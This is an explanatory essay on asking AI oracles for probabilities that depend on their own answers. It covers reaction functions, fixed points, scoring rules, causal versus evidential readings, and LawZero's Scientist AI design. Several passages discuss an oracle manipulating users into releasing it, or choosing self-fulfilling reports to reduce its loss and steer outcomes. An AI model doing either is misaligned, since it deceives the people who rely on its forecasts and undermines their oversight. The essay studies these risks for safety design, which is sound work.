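# Asking an AI oracle for probabilities conditional on its own answer

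## What does it mean to ask for a probability given the oracle's own answer?

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions" (*Thinking inside the box*, 2012). This restriction is attractive because a very capable system with a flawed goal could do great damage if it could run code, move money or give orders. An oracle can do none of these things, and people decide what to do with its answers.

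But answers have effects too. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, suppose that engineers have closed off every other channel, and the oracle's answers still affect the world through the people who read them. Their main worry is an oracle that tricks its users into releasing it. A more ordinary problem involves no trickery. If someone asks how likely an event is and acts differently because of the answer, the event's probability can change, so an answer that was correct before anyone heard it may be wrong afterwards.

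A natural next step is to ask how likely the event is given that the oracle reports a particular answer. This is a conditional probability, the chance that one thing is true if another is. A fair die shows a six with probability 1/6, but given that it shows an even number, the probability is 1/3, because six is one of three even faces. In general, the probability of B given A is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of A. With the oracle, the condition is stranger, because "given that you report 0.8" mentions the very number that the question asks for.

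### A launch that depends on its forecast

Suppose a company asks an oracle for the chance that its product launch succeeds. We call the oracle's answer its report, written p. The report can differ from the oracle's own estimate of that chance.

If the oracle gives no answer, or nobody reads it, the launch succeeds with probability 0.5. That is the baseline. If the oracle reports p, and the staff and investors read the report and respond to it, the chance of success becomes

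f(p) = 0.45 + 0.25p

This f is the reaction function, which gives the probability of the event once people have responded to a given report. Here an encouraging forecast brings in money and keeps engineers from leaving, and a gloomy one does the reverse. Raising the report by ten percentage points raises the chance of success by two and a half points, so the chance ranges only from 0.45 for a report of 0 to 0.70 for a report of 1. A report of 0.2 gives a chance of 0.5, the same as if the oracle said nothing, and any lower report makes success less likely than saying nothing would.

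For other events, the reaction function slopes downward, so a higher forecast makes the event less likely. When heavy traffic is forecast on one road, drivers take another, and the jam doesn't form.

Armstrong and O'Rourke use a straight line of the same kind in a toy experiment on company profits. A company's profit comes to 70% of what it would have been with no announcement, plus 60% of whatever figure the oracle announces. A company on course for a profit of 6 ends up with 7.8 if the oracle announces 6. The oracle knew the company's prospects perfectly and its forecast still missed by 1.8, because people heard it. (An announcement of 10.5 would have come true.)

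A meteorologist has one probability for rain tomorrow, since the forecast doesn't affect the weather. For a forecaster whose report can influence the event, *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) represents belief as a function that gives a probability of the event for each report the forecaster might make. The forecaster knows this function, but the person asking does not. So the question "what does the oracle really think the chance is?" has no single answer for the launch until somebody specifies which report to suppose, or that the oracle makes no report.

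### Three readings of one question

The question "What is the chance that the launch succeeds?" can therefore mean at least three things. To rule out ignorance as a factor, we assume that the oracle knows the baseline and the reaction function exactly. The last column of the table gives the chance of success if someone then gives the company the number as a plain forecast.

| Question | Correct answer | Chance of success once people read that number |
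|---|---|---|
| What is the chance if nobody reads your answer? | 0.5 | 0.575 |
| What is the chance if you answered 0.8? | 0.65 | 0.6125 |
| Which answer stays true once you have given it? | 0.6 | 0.6 |

All three answers are correct, even though they differ by as much as 15 percentage points. None involves a lie or a gap in the oracle's knowledge.

The answer of 0.5 is the probability if the forecast has no influence. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that this is the wrong condition for anyone who asks in order to know, because they intend to read the reply. Heitzig also denies that the influence is a defect, because people consult oracles in order to act on what they learn. The objection seems right for the company's own planning, since the company will read the forecast and 0.5 will then be too low. But 0.5 is still useful as a baseline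 to subtract when measuring how much difference a forecast makes. Training an oracle using only answers that a machine has erased unread also reduces its incentive to manipulate people.

Heitzig treats the baseline as the reaction to a refusal to answer, but people may infer something from a refusal they can see. If investors learn that the company consulted an oracle and that the oracle declined to answer, some of them will sell. In the launch example, silence and an unread answer both give 0.5 by assumption.

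The question about 0.8 is hypothetical, so answering it doesn't commit the oracle to forecasting 0.8. That would be a poor forecast, since launches that follow such a report succeed only 65% of the time. But the oracle can still correctly answer "If you answered 0.8, what would the chance be?" with 0.65, which is useful to a company that wants to know what effect an optimistic announcement would have. Asking the same question for enough different values gives the whole reaction function. Two values are enough if the function is a straight line. Here the chance is 0.45 for a report of 0 and 0.70 for a report of 1.

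What remains is the answer that is still right after people have heard it. A company that has received the figure 0.5 might try to correct for its own reaction and announce 0.575 instead. People then react to 0.575, and the chance moves to about 0.594. The corrections stop only at a report that produces itself:

p = 0.45 + 0.25p, so 0.75p = 0.45, and p = 0.6

A report p with f(p) = p is a self-consistent answer, which mathematicians call a fixed point of f. Heitzig traces the idea to economists who asked in 1954 whether a public prediction could take account of the public's response and still come true. The launch is an easy case because it has exactly one self-consistent answer. In Heitzig's story about a startup, both 0.1 and 0.9 are self-consistent, because announcing either makes it the true probability, and the question gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

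### Where such questions come up

A forecast can change the chance of what it predicts. The standard example is a market, where a price forecast that traders trust changes what they buy and sell. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The same thing happens in public policy when firms and voters respond to a published estimate of what a measure will do. Sociologists describe such effects as self-fulfilling prophecies, economists as reflexivity, and machine-learning researchers as performative prediction. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats all of these as one phenomenon that several disciplines have rediscovered.

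One could try to avoid this by asking only questions whose answers don't depend on whether anyone knows them. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise that these are the safest questions if people will always see the oracle's answer. The date of the next eclipse is a question of this kind, but the launch is not, and neither are most questions about what people will do after reading a forecast on the subject.

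An oracle that has computed an answer may need to judge whether releasing it would do harm, and it can't do that without considering the answer's own effect. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025 (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*), plans to use its design this way. Its project is Scientist AI, a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no stake in what follows from its estimates. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides the system into two main parts. The Predictor is a trained network that takes a statement, with some context, and returns a probability. The Scaffold is separate code that calls the Predictor and decides whether to release the probability or return a special symbol, "noprediction", from which the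 user learns only that no answer is coming.

To decide whether to release an answer, the Scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate two more probabilities: the chance of a harm on the designers' list if the answer is released, and the chance of the same harm if nothing is released. If the first exceeds the second by more than a threshold, the Scaffold withholds the answer. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance. The guardrail then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, and the user gets "noprediction".

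The guardrail compares two probabilities like those in the launch example, but for harm instead of success. The chance of harm if the system releases 0.55 is the value of a reaction function at 0.55, and the chance of harm if it releases nothing is a baseline. This comparison doesn't require a self-consistent answer, but it does require a sound estimate of what would follow from a particular output, even one that the system ends up withholding.

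When the Scaffold does release a number q that people will act on, Bengio and colleagues also ask that q equal the Predictor's estimate of the event's probability, supposing the system has released q. Their example is a price forecast, which should agree with how the market would move once traders saw it. Apart from notation, this is the equation that gave 0.6 for the launch.

The method depends on reliable answers to hypothetical questions about the system's own output. For training, Fornasiere and colleagues propose a question that first tells the system "you may give a different answer", then asks for the probability of an event "if you were to output q as the answer to this query". The question is repeated for different values of q. They call evaluating such suppositions accurately an open problem, and they describe the work on the system as under way. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but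 has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents a safety case that argues from stated assumptions and addresses one risk, that the predictor develops hidden goals. The safety case does not cover deliberate misuse or one-off honest mistakes.

### Why honesty pays when the forecast changes nothing

Even after the company has decided which question it is asking, it still doesn't know whether the number it gets is the oracle's real estimate. It can't check this by looking at the launch, because neither success nor failure would show that 0.6 was the right probability.

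Forecasters have a standard remedy. A scoring rule takes a reported probability and the actual outcome and returns a score. The rule is proper if a forecaster who cares only about the expected score can do no better than report what he believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier, in 1950, with the first attempt to find a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". For a single yes-or-no event, the Brier score is

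(p − x)²

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. It is a penalty, so lower is better. Some authors reverse the sign and speak of maximising a score, which changes nothing of substance.

Suppose a launch has a 0.6 chance of success whatever anyone forecasts, perhaps because the forecast stays sealed until the launch is over. An oracle that reports 0.6 incurs a penalty of 0.16 after a success and 0.36 after a failure, which averages to 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Reporting 0.8 lowers the penalty after a success to 0.04 but raises the penalty after a failure to 0.64, for an average of 0.28. Reports of 0.5 and 0.7 both average 0.25. No report has an average penalty below 0.24.

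Squaring the distance between report and outcome gives the honest report the lowest average penalty. If the penalty were the distance itself, then for an event with probability 0.6, a report of 0.6 would have an average penalty of 0.48 and a report of 1 would have an average penalty of 0.40. An oracle trained on that rule would learn to claim certainty about every event more likely than not.

The general formula shows why the Brier score works. If the true chance is q, the expected penalty for reporting p is

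(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Dishonesty affects the expected penalty only through the squared gap between p and q, which is zero when they are equal. The rest of the penalty, q(1 − q), measures how uncertain the event is, and even a perfect forecaster incurs it.

Strictly proper rules are routinely used on AI systems. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, applies the Brier score to the probabilities they submit on prediction-market questions. It contrasts this score with trading profit, which an agent can raise by betting heavily on near-certainties without forecasting any better. The logarithmic score, also strictly proper, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Oesterheld and colleagues note that current large language models train on a loss that is this score with its sign reversed, so the theory applies to how systems learn to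 predict as well as to how people grade them.

The argument for honesty depends on the sealed envelope, which keeps q fixed while p varies. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) makes two comparisons that show how much this matters. Misreporting a probability by 0.1 raises the expected penalty by only 0.01. If the true chance instead rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the expected penalty rises by 0.07, even for a forecaster who reports the chance perfectly each time. The paper is about clinical prediction, where the practical lesson is to be careful when comparing models across different groups of patients. The figures are more worrying for an oracle with influence, because a small lie adds little to the expected penalty, while making the event less uncertain can reduce it by several times as much. If the envelope is opened, q becomes f(p). The report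 then enters both parts of the formula, and the proof that honesty is best no longer applies.

### Two separate difficulties

A question about the oracle's own answer can be ambiguous because it is self-referential. It asks for a probability that depends on what the oracle reports, and the report is that same probability. Someone therefore has to specify whether to suppose that the oracle stays silent, gives a particular report, or gives whichever report turns out to be right. Even a perfectly truthful oracle with no interest in the outcome faces this problem. It could give 0.5, 0.65 and 0.6 for the launch, each labeled with the correct supposition, but it could not tell from "what is the chance of success?" which one the company wanted.

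Asking for such a probability can also go wrong because of incentives. Even if the company asks unambiguously for the report that stays true once given, which is 0.6, whether an oracle would report it depends on what its training or scoring has rewarded. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that scoring an oracle for accuracy gives it a reason to use its answers to make the world more predictable. LawZero illustrates this with a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who wants to forecast the result correctly. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. His forecast is self-consistent and earns a perfect score, but it leaves the spectators worse off.

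## Should the report be treated as evidence about the world or as a cause of the outcome?

The reaction function f(p) gives the chance of success if the oracle reports p, and that "if" has two meanings. It could mean the chance of success given that we observe the oracle report p, or the chance of success if we set the report to p, whatever the oracle would otherwise have said. The two chances were equal in the launch example because there was one launch with one baseline and only the report varied. They usually differ, because an oracle's report usually depends on facts that also affect the outcome.

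A falling barometer is evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause a storm. An oracle's report is also evidence, but people act on it, so changing the report does have some effect on the outcome. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an everyday example of an action that is both a means and a piece of evidence. Looking at cat pictures is a way to procrastinate, and it may also be a sign that the air in the room is bad.

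### A strong product or a weak one

Suppose a product is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the oracle can tell which. It reports 0.9 for a strong product and 0.2 for a weak one. Investors count any report of 0.5 or more as high, and a high report adds 0.1 to the chance of success.

| | Chance of success after a high report | Chance of success after a low report |
|---|---|---|
| Strong product | 0.9 | 0.8 |
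| Weak product | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A causal diagram of the example has three arrows, each running from a cause to its effect:

```
          product quality
            /         \
           v           v
       report ------> success
```

The report affects success because investors read it. Quality determines the report and also affects success directly. Statisticians call such a shared cause a confounder.

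An outsider who knows nothing about the product and sees a report of 0.9 should conclude that the product is strong, since only strong products get that report, and should put the chance of success at 0.9. This is ordinary conditioning, which gives P(success | report = 0.9) = 0.9 and P(success | report = 0.2) = 0.2.

Now suppose someone overwrites the oracle's report with 0.9 without looking at the product. Investors react as before, but the report no longer depends on quality, and half of the products are still weak. The chance of success is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. This is written P(success | do(report = 0.9)) = 0.6, where "do" marks an intervention, meaning that someone sets the value from outside. In the diagram, intervening on the report means ignoring the arrow into it and keeping the arrow out of it.

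Overwriting the report with 0.2 gives 0.5. So the report itself makes a difference of 0.1, as the example stipulates, while the chances that an outsider should infer from the two reports differ by 0.7. The remaining 0.6 comes from quality. In symbols, with s for quality and r for the report:

P(success | r) = Σ P(success | s, r) × P(s | r)

P(success | do(r)) = Σ P(success | s, r) × P(s)

Both sums run over strong and weak products, and they differ only in the last factor, the probability of each type. Conditioning on the report updates that probability, while intervening leaves it at one half.

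Everitt and colleagues point out that the do-operator has a meaning only once somebody has specified a causal diagram. Frequencies alone don't determine the diagram. Suppose the oracle reports before the company has built anything, and a report of 0.9 attracts engineers who then make the product strong. An outsider could see exactly the same records of reports, products and outcomes, but the arrow would now run from report to quality, and setting the report to 0.9 would give a chance of 0.9.

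### Which reports are self-consistent?

If the report is treated as evidence, both 0.9 and 0.2 look self-consistent, because the probability of success is 0.9 given a report of 0.9 and 0.2 given a report of 0.2. This does not by itself show that the oracle could choose either the optimistic or the pessimistic forecast and be accurate both ways.

The oracle does not have two self-consistent answers to choose between, because 0.2 and 0.9 are solutions for different products. Suppose it knows that this product is weak. If it reports 0.9, the chance of success is 0.3, and the report is badly wrong. If it reports 0.2, the chance is 0.2, so only 0.2 is self-consistent. For a strong product, only 0.9 is self-consistent, because a report of 0.2 would leave the chance at 0.8.

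Treating the report as an intervention while ignoring what the oracle knows is also a mistake. This calculation gives 0.6 for any high report and 0.5 for any low one, so 0.6 is the only self-consistent report. That figure would be right on average over many launches, but 0.3 too high or too low for each launch.

| How one reads "if the oracle reports p" | Chance for a report of 0.9 | Chance for a report of 0.2 | Self-consistent reports |
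|---|---|---|---|
| As evidence, quality unknown | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 and 0.2 |
| As a cause, quality unknown | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| As a cause, product known to be weak | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| As a cause, product known to be strong | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The quantity to ask for is therefore

P(event | information, do(report = p))

The quantity of interest is the probability of the outcome given everything the oracle knows about the case, with only the report set by intervention. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) aims at the same quantity for predictions about people, namely the expected outcome for a person with given features if the prediction were set to a given value. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) defines a forecast as correct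 if it equals the distribution of outcomes that would follow from setting the forecast to that value. The main text assumes that forecast and outcome share no causes, and an appendix extends the results to cases like the product, where they do.

### Why records of past reports may not reveal the effect

An oracle's own track record is poor evidence of how its reports affect outcomes. In the product example, every strong product received a report of 0.9 and every weak one a report of 0.2. These records are perfectly explained by quality alone, but also by investors making every forecast come true regardless of quality. Distinguishing the two explanations requires seeing a strong product with a low report or a weak one with a high report.

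Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that if a predictor computes its output from a person's features by a fixed rule, records of features, predictions and outcomes do not in general determine what the predictions caused. In one of their examples, a bank predicts whether borrowers will default and charges a higher interest rate to those it predicts will. The higher rate makes default more likely, and the bank can't tell from its files how much of the default rate is due to the interest it charged.

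Some randomness in the predictions solves the problem. If the company occasionally publishes a report drawn at random, the missing combinations appear in the data, and comparing strong products that got high reports with strong products that got low ones gives the 0.1 directly. Coarse predictions can also help. When a bank sorts applicants into a few risk grades, applicants just above and just below a boundary are nearly alike but get different grades, so a sudden jump in outcomes at the boundary shows the effect of the grade.

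A model that leaves out the report and predicts success from the product alone works only as long as the same oracle stays in use. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that the error after a change of predictor grows with how strongly predictions affect outcomes and how far the new predictions are from the old ones. In the original launch, each point of the report adds a quarter of a point to the chance of success. If the company switches to an oracle whose reports run 0.4 higher, the chance rises by 0.1, and the model's prediction will not include any of that rise.

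### Models that take their own outputs as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, found the same mistake in sequence models, such as large language models. These models learn to predict the next item in a series and can then generate a series themselves. The paper's minimal example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew.

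This model predicts the expert perfectly. After the expert opens box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, and it is right. Its prediction is wrong when the model itself chooses the box. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, and its choice becomes part of the series from which it predicts the next item. In the records a prize always followed the choice, so the model again predicts a prize with certainty. The correct probability is one half, which is the result of treating the choice as an intervention. If the model could observe where the prize was, conditioning and intervening would agree, because its choice would add no information about the boxes.

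Ortega and colleagues also simulate a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10%. One imitator treats its own pulls as if the expert had made them. When it pulls arm 3, that alone multiplies its odds that arm 3 is the best, compared with any other arm, by six. If the arm then pays nothing, the odds fall by a factor of three, so a failed pull still doubles the odds on arm 3. In one simulated run of 20 rounds, where arm 1 was the best, this imitator pulled arm 3 nineteen times, never tried arm 1 and won five times. It settled on a wrong arm in two of its three runs. An imitator that treated its pulls as interventions ended up pulling mostly the best arm in all three of its runs.

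An oracle trained on old forecasts can make a similar mistake. The people who made those forecasts often knew their products, so confident forecasts tended to accompany good products. If someone asks the oracle what would happen if it reported 0.9, it may treat the hypothetical 0.9 as evidence that the product is strong. The mistake can also build up within one long answer. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) describe a language model that can't tell who wrote a research paper, guesses "Maxwell", and then treats its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote it. They stress that a larger model with more data of the same kind would do no better, because the model already predicts its training data correctly.

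Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching. At each step, the model first gives a probability to each choice the expert might make, then makes its own choice, which goes into the series. The expert, who can see the hidden facts, then reveals what he would have done. The training penalty depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's choice, whatever the model chose, and no learning signal passes back through the model's choice. The model learns to predict events in the environment in the usual way, from what happened. Because its own choices carry no information about the hidden facts, the model learns over many rounds not to treat them as evidence about those facts.

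This method requires an expert who can respond to whatever the model does, so recordings aren't enough. If the model opens box 2 where the recorded expert opened box 1, the rest of the recording doesn't show what would have happened. Another recording that starts with box 2 may come from a case where the prize was elsewhere. Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open problem.

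Douglas and colleagues prove that a model can do without the expert if it trains repeatedly on the results of its own actions, and they demonstrate the improvement in simple games. Their training loop keeps the actions that lead to reward, and the same proof shows that the model converges on the best strategy for getting it. This is useful in a game but a problem for an oracle, because an oracle trained this way would learn how its reports affect the world and also learn to choose reports for those effects.

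### A requirement for Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues want the causal knowledge without that training loop. Under Requirement 3.28 of their paper, the Predictor must correctly answer questions about what would follow if the system's released answer were set to a particular value, but no learning signal may flow back through the released answer into the Predictor. Supposing a particular release is allowed to change the Predictor's probabilities for the future but not for the past, where "past" covers the training data and anything that might have helped to cause it.

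So supposing that the system releases 0.9 for the product may raise the chance that investors put in money, but it must not raise the chance that last month's laboratory tests went well. An auditor can check this by asking the Predictor how likely it is that the tests went well, and then asking again supposing that the system releases 0.9. If the second number is higher, the Predictor is treating its own output as evidence.

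Bengio and colleagues suggest training on statements that contain explicit do-notation. They also suggest setting up toy situations in which a released prediction has an effect, and adding the results to the training data. These results would provide some of the evidence about a prediction's effect that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues get from random reports. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their formal language, as defined, does not yet contain do-statements, and leave that to later work. Another obstacle is that current foundation models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow for causal intervention, as noted in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a theoretical study of agents that model themselves as part of the world.

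That study instead lets its agents treat their own actions as evidence. This matches current models and also allows some agents to cooperate where causal reasoners would not. For example, an agent playing against an exact copy of itself can reason that if it cooperates, the copy will too. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether to reason this way, in the debate between evidential and causal decision theory. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the debate with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and doesn't cause infection, but it is evidence of being infected, so an agent following evidential decision theory would avoid it. Similarly, reporting 0.9 is correlated with a strong product but doesn't make the product strong, so the causal reading is clearly right for forecasting the launch.

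Copies of the oracle are a harder case. Suppose the company and its bank each consult a separate copy. Setting one copy's report to 0.9 while the other still reports 0.2 describes a situation that will never happen, so a forecast based on it will be inaccurate. Bengio and colleagues intervene on the system's answer to a given query, which seems to cover identical copies that receive the same question but doesn't obviously cover copies that receive slightly different ones.

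Heitzig remarks that the distinction between conditioning on a report and intervening on it matters only when the predictor models the process that generates its own report. If someone hands it hypothetical reports from outside, the two coincide. That is correct if the predictor treats the number as arbitrary, and it also explains why the prize-or-frog model goes wrong, since that model mistakes its own random choice for the expert's. But choosing the number at random doesn't ensure that the predictor will treat it as arbitrary. A language model trained on thousands of forecasts by well-informed people may treat any number in its prompt as another such forecast. So it seems safer to write the intervention explicitly, as Heitzig also does where the oracle models the causes of its report.

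### Knowing the effect of a report and having a reason to use it

An oracle that correctly accounts for the effects of its reports has the information needed to steer outcomes. For a weak product, it can predict that reporting 0.9 instead of 0.2 would raise the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.3. If several possible reports would be self-fulfilling, it can predict the outcome each would bring about. Heitzig points out that a predictor scored against actual events could then choose the self-fulfilling report with the lowest loss.

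Bengio and colleagues reply that predicting consequences is different from being optimised to bring them about. A toxicologist knows which doses kill, but this knowledge gives her no reason to poison anyone. An oracle would likewise need some reason to prefer one outcome. Their design forbids any training signal that depends on the effects of releasing the oracle's answers, a condition they call consequence-invariance.

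The reply is a good answer to the claim that an oracle will steer outcomes because it knows its reports affect them. It leaves open whether the oracle could acquire a reason to steer in some other way, and if it did, accurate causal knowledge would help it steer. But keeping the oracle confused about causation would be poor protection. Suppose an oracle favours successful launches but treats its reports as evidence. It expects a 0.9 chance of success after reporting 0.9 and a 0.2 chance after the other report, so it reports 0.9 for every product. An oracle with the same preference and a correct causal model would do the same. The confused oracle misjudges how much it gains, but investors receive the same false forecast for a weak product from both.

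The people who ask the oracle also learn how a report would affect the outcome. If a company learns that a weak product would succeed 30% of the time after a report of 0.9, it can publish that number itself, and nothing in the oracle's training prevents this.

### The question can be evidence too

Intervening on the report removes one misleading source of evidence, but the fact that someone asked the question is still evidence. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets and one winner, and a ticket holder asks, "What is the chance that I have won?" Before the holder asks, the chance is one in a million. But if half of all winners would ask and only one loser in a thousand would, the chance given the question is about one in two thousand. If all million ticket holders asked separately and got that answer, the probabilities would add up to about 500, although exactly one person has won. The sum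 can exceed one because each answer rests on different evidence, namely that this particular person asked.

A company that asks only what would follow from a report of 0.9 may likewise reveal that it is thinking of announcing 0.9, and perhaps why. Estimates of f(p) from separate questions could then rest on slightly different evidence and not form a single consistent function. Hiding the real question among a thousand random ones would remove most of the hint, but would require about a thousand times as many questions. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the target probability depends only on the training data and the context written into the query, so the fact that somebody asked counts as evidence only if someone includes it in that context.

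## Can an oracle say what would follow from an answer it will not give?

In the launch example, the self-consistent report is 0.6. Suppose the oracle is going to give that report, and the company asks what the chance of success would be if the oracle reported 0.8 instead. We got 0.65 by putting 0.8 into the reaction function. An oracle that has to calculate this by conditioning on its own report can divide by zero, because it may assign zero probability to reporting 0.8.

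Suppose the oracle is deterministic, so that the same question and the same information always lead to the same report, and suppose it can foresee that report. It then gives probability 1 to reporting 0.6 and probability 0 to reporting anything else. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(success | report = 0.8) = P(success and report = 0.8) / P(report = 0.8) = 0/0

Ordinary probability theory leaves this ratio undefined. Multiplying out doesn't help, because every number x satisfies x × 0 = 0. An oracle could assign the launch a probability of 0 or 1 of succeeding after a report of 0.8, without contradicting any of its other probabilities.

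The oracle can validly condition on reporting 0.6, but this adds nothing because it already treats that report as certain. Ordinary conditioning therefore gives the company only one point of the reaction function, at the report it would have received anyway.

### Does the oracle know its own answer?

A related puzzle arises when an oracle describes what it expects to happen instead of giving a number. Suppose someone asks it how likely rain is, given that it predicts rain. If the prediction is only the oracle's expectation of rain, the question becomes "how likely is rain, given rain?" The answer is 1, and it would be 1 for any other prediction tested this way, however bad.

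This confuses rain with the word "rain" appearing on a screen, which can happen on a dry day. If the oracle's model of the world includes the word as a separate event, with its own causes and effects, the probability of rain given the word can be less than 1. But the oracle may still be certain which word will appear, and then conditioning on any other word still means dividing by zero.

One reply is that the oracle can't use its answer as an input while it is still computing that answer. Engineers can freeze the input data before the computation starts and avoid rerunning the program with its first output added to the data. The data then never includes the oracle's answer, so the oracle can't condition on it.

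A system can predict its output before computing it, even though it cannot read off an answer that does not yet exist. An oracle with records of its past reports can guess the next one, just as an outsider could. It might also start from a crude description of itself, such as "this machine's forecasts usually come true", and work out which report fits. In the launch example, solving for 0.6 takes one line of algebra.

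Self-prediction has limits. An oracle that tried to foresee its answer by simulating itself in full would have to simulate the simulation, and so on, until it ran out of computing power or switched to a cruder method. And if its reports drift in a predictable direction and it learns to anticipate the drift, this changes the reports again and makes its predictions of them worse. So a realistic oracle would probably have a good but imperfect idea of what it will report. It would give a report of 0.8 a tiny probability instead of zero, and could then divide by that probability.

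### Ways to avoid the division by zero

Being unsure of one's own output is enough to make the conditional probability defined, but not to make it the number the company wants. Suppose the oracle thinks there is a 2% chance that it will report 0.8. Most of this, 1.5%, is the chance that the rest of its calculation will reveal a better product, one that would succeed 80% of the time after such a report. The other 0.5% is the chance that a glitch changes the output and nothing else, in which case the launch succeeds 65% of the time. Then

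P(success | report = 0.8) = (0.015 × 0.8 + 0.005 × 0.65) / 0.02 ≈ 0.76

The company wanted 0.65, the effect of the report on the product it has. The other 0.11 arises because a report of 0.8 would be evidence that the product is good. The calculation is also sensitive to small errors. If the oracle overestimates the probability of "success and a report of 0.8" by only 0.001, its answer rises by 0.05. Such errors grow as the oracle gets better at predicting its own report, because the denominator, the probability of a report of 0.8, shrinks.

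*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents that start out uncertain about themselves. They predict their own actions along with what they will observe, so they have to learn about themselves as well as the rest of the universe. In the most idealised version, they start from a Solomonoff prior, which gives some weight to every computable hypothesis and more to simpler ones, so no agent begins certain of what it will do. The paper shows that these agents can form consistent predictions of one another, including predictions of each other's predictions to any depth. This is a theory of ideal reasoners, since no computer can calculate a Solomonoff prior exactly. It also wouldn't remove the extra 0.11, because the agents treat their own actions as evidence.

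A small amount of real randomness works better. Suppose that on 1% of occasions a machine replaces the oracle's report with one of the 101 values 0.00, 0.01, ..., 1.00, each equally likely. An oracle that would otherwise report 0.6 now gives 0.8 a probability of about one in ten thousand. All of that probability comes from the random draw, which is unrelated to the product, so the ratio is 0.65. Any chance above zero is enough for the logic to work. But the oracle has to know about the draw, the draw has to be independent of everything else that affects the launch, and the company has to accept that investors will occasionally read a meaningless number. If the oracle might also arrive at 0.8 by itself, as in the 2% example, random draws account for only about half a percent of the cases in which the report is 0.8. The company should then ask about a report of 0.8 *that the machine drew at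 random*.

One can also use a causal model instead of conditioning. Bengio and colleagues use models in which an equation computes each variable from its causes and some independent noise. In the launch example, suppose the noise is a number u, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the launch succeeds if u is less than 0.45 + 0.25 × report. Another equation fixes the report at 0.6. To suppose a report of 0.8, one replaces 0.6 with 0.8 in that equation and leaves the equation for success unchanged. This gives a 0.65 chance of success without dividing by the probability of a 0.8 report, as conditioning would.

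The same model describes how a launch would respond to each report. If u is below 0.60, the launch succeeds after either report, and if u is above 0.65, it fails after either. In the remaining 5% of cases, it succeeds after a report of 0.8 and fails after a report of 0.6. These three types of launch have ordinary probabilities even if nobody ever reports 0.8. Bengio and colleagues mention such "response variables" as one way to add interventions to their formal framework.

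This approach assumes that the equation for success would stay the same if something other than the oracle set the report. That assumption could fail, because investors who found out that somebody had overwritten the oracle's number would react to the tampering. The approach also assumes that the oracle has the right equations. Heitzig explicitly assumes that the oracle has an estimate of what would happen for every possible answer.

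In Heitzig's suggested implementation, a network takes the facts of the case and a hypothetical report as inputs and returns the chance of the event. Separate code tries out candidate reports and chooses which to release. A report of 0.8 is an input to the network, like the price of the product. The network doesn't have to assign a probability to that report being chosen, so this method avoids the division by zero more simply than the others. It does require the network to have learned that the number stands for something people will read, and to give sensible outputs for values that no real report has had.

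A network will return some number in any case. Bengio and colleagues keep the Predictor's outputs strictly between 0 and 1 during training, but they define its target uniquely only when the supposition and the data have a positive joint probability. If someone asks about a supposition with probability zero, the Predictor may return a normal-looking probability such as 0.3, with no error message, even though its target gives no standard for judging that number right or wrong.

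### Building statements about the system's own answers

A system can estimate something about its released answers only if its language contains statements about them. This could be circular, because the system should be able to take questions about any statement, each question has a released answer, and further statements can be made about each released answer.

Bengio and colleagues build the language in levels. The base level contains statements about the world, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030", which users can combine with "and" and "not". Each higher level adds statements about the answers that the system releases to questions about the level below. There is no highest level, and the full language contains every statement that appears at any level.

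Each added statement is about a single binary digit of a released number. "The first binary digit of the released answer to the Montreal question is 1" means the system put the chance of rain at one half or more. Enough such statements can specify any report up to the system's precision, and a further digit records whether the system released a prediction at all.

A statement about an answer is always at a higher level than the question being answered. The sentence "the released answer to this very question is below 0.5" therefore never enters the language this way, because the question would have to exist before the sentence it asks about.

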